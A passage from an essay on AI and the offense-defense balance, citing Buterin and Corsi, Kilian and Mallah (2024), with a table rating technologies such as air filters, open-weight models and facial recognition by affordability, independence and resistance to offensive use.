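Defenses have to be cheap because the hegemon can buy expensive ones that the others cannot. They also have to require little skill. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, point out that people with little technical knowledge or poor internet access may be unable to use AI for defense.

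A holder must also be able to keep using the technology if its maker or government objects. Open-weight models allow this, but they lag behind the best closed models. Openness also helps attackers. Corsi and colleagues note that restricting access to an AI system reduces misuse but also slows the spread of defenses.

The last condition is the hardest for AI to meet. Buterin wants tools that are naturally better at building and protecting than at destroying, but Corsi and colleagues describe advanced AI as generally neutral between attack and defense. Software that learns to recognize unusual activity can catch intruders, but it can also help them avoid looking unusual. Products made with AI may meet the condition better than AI itself. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help attackers or defenders, while a patch mainly helps whoever installs it.

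Corsi and colleagues also treat society as a single party that AI can harm or protect. This is useful for judging the overall effects of a new model, but it can hide a conflict between a government and its people. Cameras throughout a city may reduce crime, but they may also make it easier for the city's ruler to arrest opponents.

| Technology | Can a small holder afford it? | Can it use it without permission? | Is it hard to turn into attack? |
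| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air filter | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Solar panels and batteries | Often | Usually | Yes |
| Small open-weight model that finds software flaws | Often | Yes | No |
| Rented frontier model | Often | No | No |
| Citywide facial recognition | No | No | No |
| Missile defense | No | Only if it has its own | No, because it can protect an attacker from retaliation |

Even an air filter can help an attacker if only the attacker has one. A hegemon that had filtered the air in its own buildings could release a disease elsewhere with less fear for its own people, much as Stateground could after Countryland built its wall. If the other holders had filters too, the disease would be a much weaker weapon. A program that paid for filters in the poorest towns first would protect dispersed holders better than one that left each holder to buy its own, because the hegemon could always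 buy first.
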